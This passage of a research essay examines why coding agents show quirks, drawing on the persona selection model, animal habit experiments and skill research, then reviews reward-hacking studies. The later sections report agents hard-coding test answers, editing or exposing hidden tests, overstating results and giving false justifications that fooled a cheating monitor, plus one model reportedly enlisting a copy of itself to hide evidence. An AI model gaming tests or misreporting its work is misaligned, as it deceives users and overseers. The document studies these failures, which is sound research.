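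The persona account can be worded to fit any tic. We could say that the model has learned that the Assistant searches before answering, or that the Assistant is someone who renames variables. In a play by Molière, a medical candidate explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, which only restates the effect. Saying that the Assistant is someone who does this has the same flaw unless we can also infer something from it about the Assistant's other behaviour.

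*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. The speaker may behave differently in different situations, but persona and situation together should predict the behaviour. Since style counts, a habit of saying "Perfect!" can be part of a persona. But attributing the habit to a persona explains little, because it predicts only that the phrase will recur.

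A broader trait would explain the behaviours better. *LLMs roleplay characters* remarks that the person base models came up with seems to talk in a "customer service voice all the time". An employee who badly wants to impress a supervisor might look up an easy fact, tidy a file unasked, oversell the result, and might even rig a test. That desire to impress would connect all four behaviours. If it does, they should rise and fall together from one model to the next, and telling the agent that nobody will judge its work should reduce them all. The comment that labels the special case still fits badly with this explanation.

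In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants took on traits from human characters they resembled after fine-tuning only on third-person stories about those characters. Researchers could also test the trait directly by fine-tuning a model on stories about a programmer who is anxious to please, with no mention of tests, searches or renaming. If the model then showed more of the tics, the trait would help explain them. The persona would add nothing to the explanation if the model picked up each tic only after reading stories that depicted it.

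Researchers could also check for tics in the base model. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out that, under PSM, the base model should already contain all the ingredients of the Assistant's persona, and asks how much of a trained model's behaviour we can understand by questioning the base model. To look for tics, researchers could have a base model continue the record of a coding session with a helpful assistant. Any tic that appeared would have a source in the pre-training text, although that text might include records of earlier coding agents.

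### Where a reflex would fit

Marks and colleagues leave open how complete PSM is. They ask whether someone who fully understood the Assistant would ever be surprised by the AI system. They consider it more important for safety to know whether all the system's agency comes from the Assistant. By agency they roughly mean preferring some future outcomes, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring those outcomes about. A tic may involve none of this, so it could surprise someone who fully understood the Assistant without being a sign of another agent inside the model.

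The *operating-system view* treats the language model as a neutral simulation engine and the Assistant as a person inside the simulation. Only the simulated characters have agency. In the strict version, the trained model still only predicts text, so a tic has to be something it predicts the Assistant would do. A looser version allows lightweight changes to the engine, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whatever the simulation produces. Training could likewise have added a reflex, a small rule that inserts a search or a stock phrase regardless of which character is speaking. This reflex would not involve a hidden agent, but you could not predict it from the Assistant's character.

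The *shoggoth view*, named after a fictional alien creature, is the opposite extreme. On this view, the language model has its own, possibly inscrutable, goals, and the Assistant is a mask. This explains a reflex poorly, because it is hard to think of any goal that requires new variable names in an invoice file. Marks and colleagues also doubt strong forms of the view, because trained models usually show no consistent goals outside chats. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a fragment of a data file and completed the file.

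In the *router view*, which lies between these two, post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing among personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a system trained to keep users engaged. It estimates the probability that the user is getting bored and switches personas when that probability gets too high. The system as a whole then pursues engagement, even if none of its personas wants to.

In a coding agent, the reflex could be a switch between personas. After a third failed test, the model might switch from playing a careful programmer to playing a corner-cutter, which would explain why special-casing tends to come late. It would also mean that no single character has to show all four behaviours. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the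 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer those questions as Bob. The system would then deceive its users although neither persona ever lies. Similarly, a corner-cutter might openly label a special case in the code, and a cheerful persona might then write the closing message without giving the special case any thought.

This explanation can be tested, because a change of persona should change other traits too. After a switch to the corner-cutting persona, we would expect fewer checks and sloppier work elsewhere. If the agent special-cases one test but remains as careful as before in everything else, it is hard to argue that its persona has changed.

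If a verbal tic also appeared when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, that would not rule out a persona as its source. Marks and colleagues found that the Assistant's preferences can shape text in the user's voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem, which the model prefers, and a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. Defenders of the operating-system view can call this bias leakage from the Assistant, and they could explain the tic the same way.

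### Will personas remain central?

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the agency of trained models to remain largely persona-based. The first is that post-training may mostly amplify what the model can already do, though they too find evidence for and against this. Models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seem to acquire new abilities from scratch.

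Their other reason is that reusing personas is an easy way for a model to do well in post-training. A model that can simulate many people pursuing many goals can already pursue goals flexibly, and developers mostly train it to act as a helpful, knowledgeable person would. Learning also tends to adapt existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones in different vertebrates.

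This argument is much weaker for tics. Reusing personas saves the model from learning goal-directed behaviour from scratch, which would take a lot of training. A reflex needs only a link between a cue and a response, so the model could learn it with little training and without involving a persona. All the agent's goals could still come from personas while its reflexes developed separately.

Marks and colleagues also report that they have "not intuitively found" PSM to have become a weaker predictor during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and it is weak evidence about tics, which could multiply without changing anyone's overall sense of the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues do expect that much larger post-training would leave more room for agency outside the persona.

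*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), is more sceptical. It argues that reasoning models outperform GPT-4.5 with fewer parameters because they do something other than simulate a persona. It grants that Claude has kept a somewhat similar persona through RL with automatically checked rewards. But it argues that after far more of this training, Claude is unlikely to resemble a person who acquired the same quirks by human means. If so, calling an agent "tidy" would tell us less about its other behaviour than calling a colleague tidy would.

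Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, thinks RL will distort the Assistant rather than replace it with another character. In a comment on the post, he quoted the scenario's description of how this might happen. A model first gathers information to be more helpful. Reasoning from the goal to the action takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, and the model ends up gathering information for its own sake. This is a forecast rather than a finding, but it would explain a needless search well, and it closely resembles how a habit forms.

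A co-author of the post asked whose goals these would be. Kokotajlo answered that they would be the Assistant's, though he thought the distinction between the Assistant and the model would be breaking down by then. The co-author asked whether he meant something that descends from the Assistant but looks less and less like any persona in the pre-training text, as mammals' forelimbs have diverged from their common ancestor's. Kokotajlo agreed.

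If he is right, it is unsurprising that some of an agent's behaviour resembles no character, but PSM also becomes much less useful. Its predictions depend on what we know about the people and characters in the training text. Once the Assistant no longer resembles any of them, asking what sort of person would rename those variables doesn't help, and we would do better to look at what training rewarded.

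## What do habit, skill and reinforcement history each predict?

Even if we knew everything that training rewarded, we still wouldn't know what controls the behaviour now. Two rats may have earned the same number of pellets by pressing the same lever, yet one presses because it wants a pellet and the other because pressing has become its response to the lever. We can tell them apart only once the pellets lose their value. Psychologists built the modern study of habit on this difference, which also separates habit from skill.

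### Rats that no longer want the food

In the early twentieth century, Edward Thorndike proposed that reward stamps in a link between a situation and a response. Once the link exists, the animal can respond without any idea of what the response will bring. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what their actions lead to. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that the two theories make different predictions about a rat that has learned to press a lever for food and then stops wanting the food. Tolman's theory predicts that the rat will press less, while Thorndike's predicts that it will carry on. The predictions also differ for a rat whose presses no longer produce the food.

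Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then used illness to give one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food, so illness alone could not explain a difference between the groups. Because the lever delivered no food during the test, the rats could not learn then that pressing brought food they now found disgusting, and had to rely on what they already knew. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group, so they must have known that pressing produced that food.

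In 1982, Adams varied how much training rats received in pressing a lever for food. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the food had lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food. By the standard test, long practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

Dickinson argued in *Actions and Habits* (1985) that repetition itself might not cause habits. A well-trained rat presses the lever at a steady, high rate, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses less. Habits also form more readily when the first press after a certain time earns food, because pressing faster then earns hardly any more. Training can put a coding agent in a similar position. If nearly every attempt includes a web search, there are too few attempts without one to tell whether the search made any difference.

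Habits also depend on their cues. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment in which a strong self-reported habit of eating popcorn at the cinema predicted how much stale popcorn people ate in a cinema, but not in a meeting room. For a coding agent, the cue would be something earlier in its context, such as the wording of an error message. If special-casing is a habit, rewording that message could make the agent do it less often, even with the same task and goal.

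### Stored values or mere repetition

Long training does not always produce a habit in rats. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) describe two exceptions in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. Rats that work for two different foods with two different actions still respond to devaluation after extensive training. Going to the food tray, the last action before the reward, also remains sensitive to devaluation, though the evidence for this is weaker.

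Daw and colleagues explain this by supposing that the brain works out the value of an action in two ways. It can search forward through the likely consequences, or it can look up a number stored from past experience, called a cached value. Both estimate the same quantity:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, b)

Q(s, a) is the probability of eventually getting a reward after taking action a in situation s and choosing the best actions from then on. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The sum covers every possible next situation, and the maximum covers every action b available there. At the end of the task, Q is the probability that the final situation brings a reward.

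The forward search calculates this sum afresh each time. The cached value changes only after experience. Daw and colleagues use a version that also tracks how uncertain each value is, but the basic rule, known as Q-learning, is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and s′ is now the situation that actually followed. After the last action, the reward replaces the maximum. The stored number does not record what the outcome was. When the food becomes disgusting, a forward search lowers the value of pressing at once, but the cached value stays the same until the rat presses again and experiences the result.

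In this model, whichever estimate is more certain controls the action. Forward search makes better use of limited experience, so it usually controls the action early in training. But each extra step of the search adds error, so with practice the cached value takes over. Going to the food tray is only one step from the reward, so the search adds little error there. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, and forward search keeps its advantage. Brain lesions support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to one region stay goal-directed even after long training, while damage to other regions makes even moderately trained rats ignore devaluation.

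Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, argue that a habit needs no stored value at all. In their model, an action becomes habitual because the animal has recently taken it. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a rule of this kind:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · [ 1 − H(s, a) ] for the action taken

H(s, b) ← H(s, b) + α · [ 0 − H(s, b) ] for every other action

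H is the strength of the habit and starts at 0.5. The rule doesn't include reward, but reward still matters indirectly because animals tend to repeat rewarded actions. Thorndike had already proposed both ideas. According to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, his law of exercise says that people repeat earlier actions whether or not they were rewarded, and it is much less well known than his law of effect.

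Both rules predict that a well-trained rat will go on pressing after devaluation, but they differ on what happens when the rat presses and gets nothing. Suppose α is 0.1 and the rat makes 20 rewarded presses. The cached value rises from 0 to 0.88 and the habit strength from 0.5 to 0.94. After ten more presses without food, the cached value has fallen to 0.31, but the habit strength has risen to 0.98. If habits work by repetition alone, something else has to interrupt the response before it can weaken.

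Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tried to separate the effects of repetition and reward in people. They varied how often participants made a choice independently of how much it was rewarded, and in a second task they gave no external reward at all. Choices that participants had made more often in training became more habitual, which supports the idea that repetition forms habits. But the laboratory measures of habit did not agree with one another, and none was associated with the habits people reported in everyday life, so it is uncertain how far the result applies outside these tasks.

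The repetition rule closely resembles supervised fine-tuning. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning raises the score of the example's token in proportion to 1 − π, where π is that token's current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that other token's probability. This is the repetition rule with π in place of H, although in practice training can't adjust each score separately, because the scores depend on shared parameters. RL multiplies the same update by the advantage, so repeating an action strengthens it only if the attempt scored above average. A quirk that an agent copied from its teacher's examples could therefore be a habit in Miller and colleagues' sense even if it never earned a reward.

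### Five failed attempts to create habits in people

De Wit and colleagues spent several years trying to turn people's actions into habits through long training, and failed in all five experiments. Each experiment compared shorter with longer training, then made at least one outcome worthless and withheld feedback during the test. So we can't assume that heavily trained agents will have many habits.

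In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals in response to signals to avoid shocks to their wrists. Some had two training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other, and longer training did not significantly reduce this difference. The second experiment replaced the shocks with loud noises and gave some participants 96 trials per signal over two days. It was also inconclusive, and the group with the most training was, if anything, more responsive to the change than the group with 48 trials.

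The third experiment used coins that lost their value in an imaginary stock market crash. The last two tried to repeat a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, until then the only one to find the effect in people. Participants pressed keys for snacks and then ate as much of one snack as they wanted. In one of these experiments, the longer-trained group made 8,642 presses on average and the shorter-trained group 1,897, yet both groups adjusted equally well. In each of the last three experiments, the data favoured, by about four to one, a model in which the length of training made no difference.

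People could still have habits despite these failures. Participants still pressed somewhat for snacks they no longer wanted, as they would if pressing had become a habit. Perhaps the training was too short, since one diary study found that a new habit took 66 days on average to form. Attentive volunteers may also be able to suppress a habit when the experimenter has just told them that the outcome is worthless. But the failures undermine the assumption that more practice makes people's actions less responsive to their goals.

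They also exposed a weakness in the test. Someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or weak control over their actions, or may have forgotten which response produced which outcome. De Wit and colleagues point out that when people with obsessive-compulsive disorder failed one version of the test, their failures were associated with poor knowledge of what each response produced, not with their knowledge of which response matched which cue.

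Newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a phone game made players less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had more training and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour, though nobody has yet compared it with other measures of habit. The strength of the devaluation matters too. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue prompts people to act. The cue kept its effect when people had merely eaten their fill, but lost much of it when the reward became completely worthless.

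How much RL an agent has had is therefore poor evidence that its tics are habits. A fair test would have to check that the agent registered the change of goal and compare versions of the model with different amounts of training.

### Skill, and the solution that gets in the way

Practice also makes actions automatic without making them useless. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a learner driver, who plans every manoeuvre at first but soon changes gear without thinking. The driver will still stop changing gear when the car is parked.

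Gordon Logan's instance theory (1988) explains how this can happen. A person who is asked which letter comes three places after B first has to count through the alphabet. Each time they solve the problem, they store a memory of the answer. The next time, they count and try to retrieve all the stored memories at once, and whichever finishes first determines the response. Suppose that each memory independently has a 20% chance of being retrieved within half a second. With ten memories, the chance of retrieving at least one in that time is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The theory predicts that practice will speed up answers to familiar problems but help little with new ones, for which no answer is stored.

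A skill can serve the goal and still be a bad choice. Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 by asking people to measure out water with three jars. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to get 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, pour off enough to fill the first once and the third twice, and keep the rest:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several problems solved by the same method, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling the first jar and pouring off 3 (23 − 3 = 20). Most of the practised group used the long method, while people without the practice nearly always found the short one. A later problem asked for 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3. The long method gives 42, so only the short one works (28 − 3 = 25), and many of the practised people failed to solve it.

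People in this experiment still cared about the goal, but the practised method came to mind first and kept them from looking for a better one. The agent's search about February fits this well, because searching finds the right answer but takes more work than remembering it. The skill account predicts that needless searches will be most common on questions that resemble those where searching used to help.

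Luchins also had some people write "Don't be blind" on their answer sheets before the later problems. This reduced use of the long method but did not eliminate it. A general warning can prompt people to look for alternatives, but it doesn't identify where the practised method goes wrong.

Special-casing fits the skill account less easily. Returning 61 for one pair of dates serves the goal of passing the test but not the goal of counting days correctly. To call it a skill, we have to assume the agent was trying to pass the test, and the theory of skill gives us no reason to think it was.

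### Pigeons, accidents and what the learner brings

In 1948, B. F. Skinner described how a reward could strengthen a response that had not produced it. He placed hungry pigeons in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals whatever they did. Six of the eight developed a distinct routine. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum. Skinner argued that if a bird happened to be turning when the food arrived, it would turn more often afterwards, which made it more likely to be turning when the next food arrived.

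John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and in 1971 published second-by-second records of what the birds did. Shortly before each feeding, the birds mostly pecked. Turning and pacing came earlier in the interval, when food was least likely. Coincidence with food could not explain the pecking. Early in training, the birds usually had their heads in the food opening when the food arrived, so coincidence should have strengthened that response, but pecking replaced it. Pigeons eat by pecking, and they seem to peck when they expect food. A history of rewards therefore can't explain a behaviour without an account of what the learner already tended to do.

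That correction applies to language models better than Skinner's original account does. Under GRPO, giving every answer the same reward would teach an agent nothing. When Shao and colleagues rewarded a maths model at random, it wrote more of the unexecuted Python that already appeared in most of its answers, much as the pigeons' routines came from behaviour they already had.

Reinforcement history also predicts how behaviour ends. When reward stops, a response normally fades, which psychologists call extinction. It fades more slowly if reward had been intermittent. For an animal that received food after every press, even two failures in a row are unusual, but if one press in ten earned food, ten failures in a row would have occurred by chance 35% of the time. Extinguished responses often return after a rest or in a different place, so extinction seems to suppress them rather than erase them.

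How often a response occurs is a poor guide to how hard it is to disrupt. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* argues that the rate of a response depends mainly on how closely reward follows it, while its resistance to disruption depends mainly on how much reward is associated with the situation. If agents work the same way, an occasional tic could still be hard to remove when it appears in situations where the agent usually succeeds.

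The comparison fails for extinction, the fading of a behaviour once it is no longer rewarded. A deployed agent's parameters normally stay fixed, so a needless search that fails in a hundred sessions will be just as likely in the next. Further training without the old reward may not help either, because training doesn't consistently encourage or discourage a search that no longer affects the score. Withdrawing the reward can stop a tic from growing, but eliminating the tic generally requires a penalty or an alternative that scores better.

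### Which explanations compete?

Reinforcement history explains where a response came from, while habit and skill explain what controls it now. Past rewards could have produced a habit, a skill or a persona, so attributing a tic to RL does not show which of them is responsible.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, make a similar distinction for studies that describe AI systems as anxious or addicted. If a model shows a behaviour and an otherwise identical copy that skipped a certain piece of training doesn't, then the training caused the behaviour. But the comparison doesn't show which process the training set up. They cite an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by receiving a shock after seeing it, by watching another person receive one, or by only being told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted alike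 when the face was visible. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, only those who had received a shock or watched someone receive one still reacted.

Unlike rats, language models are trained on text that describes how people with habits behave, so a model might keep searching after a search has become pointless because it is writing a character who would do that. Schulz and Scheuber argue that researchers have to rule out such explanations before claiming that a machine shares a human process. Training text is less likely to describe a tic that follows a precise cue in an error message than one that fits a familiar type of person, so the first kind would be harder to explain this way.

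Habit and skill are competing explanations of a tic, because a response can't both follow the current goal and ignore it. But one may turn into the other with training, and some tics may be habits and others skills. The persona account conflicts with both only in what else it predicts will change along with the tic, such as honesty outside coding.

The accounts also predict different responses to instructions, though the human evidence is mixed. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes experiments with if-then plans, in which people decide in advance how to respond to a particular cue. These plans disrupted a response that participants had practised for five days, but they did not stop people from smoking. In another study, they reduced slips more than a general intention to avoid an outcome did. A planning technique that de Wit and colleagues tried in their coin experiment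 had no effect. If special-casing is a habit, "if a test fails for the third time, stop and report it" should work better than "write honest code". If it comes from the Assistant's character, the appeal to honesty should work at least as well and should also affect other behaviour.

The table gives the predictions for a tic with only one source. Real tics may have several. The entries for reinforcement history are conditional because its predictions depend on what training rewarded.

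| | Persona | Habit | Skill | Reinforcement history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on cues | Appears wherever the agent plays the same character, even in unfamiliar situations | Appears when the cue from training is present and is rare without it | Appears on tasks that resemble those where the method used to work | Appears in situations like those where training rewarded it |
| Change of goal | Changes if the character would care about the new goal | Continues at first, even when the outcome is worthless | Stops or adapts once the agent registers the change | Depends on whether training rewarded adapting to different goals |
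| Spread to unrelated traits | Spreads if the behaviour is typical of one sort of person | Does not spread | Carries over to similar tasks, but not to traits such as honesty | Spreads only if training rewarded the other behaviour too, or if the situations are similar |
| Response to instructions | Responds to a description of a different character, with effects on other behaviour | Responds weakly to general requests and better to a plan tied to the cue | Responds well to a clear statement of the goal or the cost | Responds as far as training rewarded following such instructions |
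| What removes it | Training that makes a different character more likely | Removing the cue, or training another response to it | Practice on tasks where the method fails or a simpler one does better | Further training that penalises it or rewards an alternative |

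## Why do coding agents write code that only passes the tests?

Special-casing is the best documented of the four behaviours, partly because Anthropic investigated it before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. In that model's system card, Anthropic attributes special-casing to reward hacking during RL. User testing missed it because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared in coding sessions after repeated failures. Anthropic found it by using automatic classifiers to scan training transcripts for unwanted behaviour, then made it rarer but did not eliminate it. In the card, Anthropic advises developers to watch for long cycles of editing and retesting a single file, and for comments that mention a particular test.

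### A heuristic triggered by failure?

Some readers of the card thought special-casing looked more like a heuristic triggered by failure than an attempt to earn reward. In one session from the card that supports this reading, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to speed up a program that trains a neural network. It made the program seven times faster with all tests passing, compared with four times faster for the human baseline. It kept looking for improvements, and a later change broke some of the tests. The model then added code that recognised the test conditions and filled in the expected values, though it could have gone back to the version that worked. The final version ran more slowly than the earlier working version, but the model described it as much faster.

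An agent that wanted the best result would have gone back to its earlier version. The hack helped neither the user nor the score, as we would expect if failing tests trigger hacks regardless of what they achieve. But this is a single session, and the model may have lost track of the earlier version, in which case the hack could have looked like its best remaining option.

RL could easily produce such a heuristic. Suppose that honest attempts at a very hard training task always fail, and one attempt in eight passes by hard-coding the answers. GRPO would reinforce that attempt strongly, as it does any rare success. The model writes the hack when its context is already full of failed tests, so training strengthens the hack particularly in that context. On easy tasks, honest attempts also pass, so the hack has no advantage.

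There is some evidence that RL makes hacks more common. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which RL raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. It also cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on examples of which only 1% contained cheating primed it for severe hacking during later RL.

### Rates that depend on the test

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports a test on hard coding problems, chosen because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already shown some tendency to cheat on them. A classifier flagged 44% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions as cheating, compared with 9% for Opus 4 and 4% for Sonnet 4. Hidden tests put the rates at 23%, 13% and 12%. Choosing problems based on the older model's failures probably exaggerates the improvement. But the rate also fell in one of Anthropic's training environments, from 54%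 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 15% for Opus 4 and 13% for Sonnet 4.

Between the two generations, Anthropic closed loopholes in its training environments, made the reward harder to game and brought the instructions closer to what the reward measured. If past rewards cause special-casing, these changes should reduce it. But Anthropic made them together, so the result doesn't show which of them worked.

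*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) quotes later results from a second version of the problem set, which Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On this version, the classifier flagged 14% of Sonnet 4's solutions, up from 4% on the first version, and the hidden tests caught 5%, down from 12%. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1% on both measures.

Hacking rates are much higher when no honest solution can pass. Anthropic also set tasks with a hidden flaw, such as a bug in one of the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked 78% of these, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each hacked 51%. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports rates on impossible coding problems of 45.0% for Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Mythos Preview. These rates are lower, but it is unclear how similar the two sets of problems were.

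The trend also depends on what counts as a hack. Gabor and colleagues found no significant change in the hacking rate over time across all the models they tested, although it fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They warn that hacking may have moved to harder tasks than the ones they used. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that reward hacking was far more common in newer models. When it switched to a stricter setup, Claude Opus 4.8's score on one benchmark fell from 91.16% to 82.03%. But Cursor studied agents that had access to known fixes, and an agent can copy a fix without special-casing anything.

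### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a public benchmark of impossible tasks, made by taking problems from two existing coding benchmarks and altering the tests to contradict the written description. The one-off version has a single test that requires a wrong value, while the conflicting version has tests that require two different results for the same thing. The prompt tells the agent to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so it can pass only by disobeying, and the ideal score is zero.

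On 349 tasks repairing real software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 self-contained programming problems, it cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Part of the difference may come from the setup, since agents had tools for the repair tasks but not for these problems. In most comparisons, agents cheated more when the setup was more elaborate. Zhong and colleagues suspect that this is because developers mostly post-train models with tools. If they are right, having tools may be part of what prompts models to cheat.

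The evidence that failure triggers cheating is mixed. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting repair tasks from 33% to 38%. The increase is small, but agents could run the tests themselves, so even those with one submission may have seen failures. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, which is surprising if cheating comes from desperation. Zhong and colleagues point out that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code. The cheating rate therefore reflects a model's ability to cheat as well as its willingness.

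In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents ten minutes for each of 154 programming contest problems, in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. The tests were sound for 145 of the problems, so these could be solved honestly. On them, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases, Claude Code in 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI in none. Claude Code, which used Sonnet 4, also wrote rough solutions for 20.7% of these problems. Such solutions might cover many of the test inputs without solving the general problem. The other nine problems had tests that were wrong or rejected valid answers. On these, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

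Nine problems are too few to estimate precise rates, but the contrast matches Anthropic's remark that special-casing appears when tests conflict. Gabor and colleagues also suggest that Claude might hack more than Gemini because it tends to make many quick edits, each followed by another reminder that the tests are failing, while Gemini often thinks for a long time before writing anything.

### Code that is only incomplete

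Code can pass the visible tests and fail elsewhere even when the agent hasn't deliberately cheated. SpecBench contains 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check whether the features work together. Every agent came close to passing all the visible tests, but many programs did much worse on the hidden ones. For every tenfold increase in program size, the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

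Zhao and colleagues call any such gap reward hacking, but that definition is too broad to explain what drives an agent. They inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. In one typical case, a database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because features that worked separately failed when a query combined them. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if the cause is limited ability. Even a C compiler that Claude built under continuous human supervision had a gap, passing 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the tests used during its development had never covered.

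One agent, asked to write a C compiler, cheated by storing the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looking them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

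So selection by test score can favour a hack even when the model's parameters stay fixed, and even when no language model is involved. Gabor and colleagues recall GenProg, a program that repaired software by random variation and selection. When asked to sort a list, it returned an empty one, because the test checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg had no persona, so code that only passes the tests is not by itself evidence of one, although a persona could still be the cause in a language model.

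### New methods and fixed patterns

Some recent hacks are too inventive to be simple reflexes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

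The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon by finding how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and that it normally counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, the horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raised it to more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

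An agent can find an unfamiliar flaw and combine several steps to exploit it only if it chooses those steps based on where they lead. Habit doesn't explain this, which suggests either a goal or a skill. We can't tell from the hacks alone whether the agent cares about its score or is applying a well-practised method of working out what a check requires.

Other hacks are more uniform. Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating on conflicting repair tasks into four methods. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, used each method more than 14% of the time, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of cases. Making the tests read-only was especially effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which often failed to find another method or didn't try. An agent determined to pass would have looked for one. This looks more like habit, though a strong preference for the easiest method would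 produce the same pattern.

Hacks that gain the agent nothing are the best candidates for habit. In one of Anthropic's impossible tasks, only one of four tests was failing, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased all four. In EvilGenie, Claude Code hard-coded answers to three of the problems with sound tests, but it covered only a few test cases each time, and at least two of the programs still failed visible tests. Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the testing script after its solution had passed, so the deletion couldn't have been an attempt to pass. Gabor and colleagues think this came from training the model to clean up its own test files. If so, the model was applying a useful response where it was unwelcome.

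### What the agents write, and whether instructions help

Agents often recognise that a hack is unwanted and write it anyway, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude Opus 4 couldn't work out why a test expected the value 10. It wrote code that returned 10 in that case, commented "This is clearly a hack", tried a few alternatives and then submitted the hack. In another session, it concluded that the tests rested on a misunderstanding but added a workaround because "we need to pass these tests".

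Other explanations are less candid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased a test against explicit instructions and called the result "reasonably general". Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted its task and justified it as "backward compatibility", which convinced the model monitoring it for cheating. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Opus 4.1 had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had seen the model try to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

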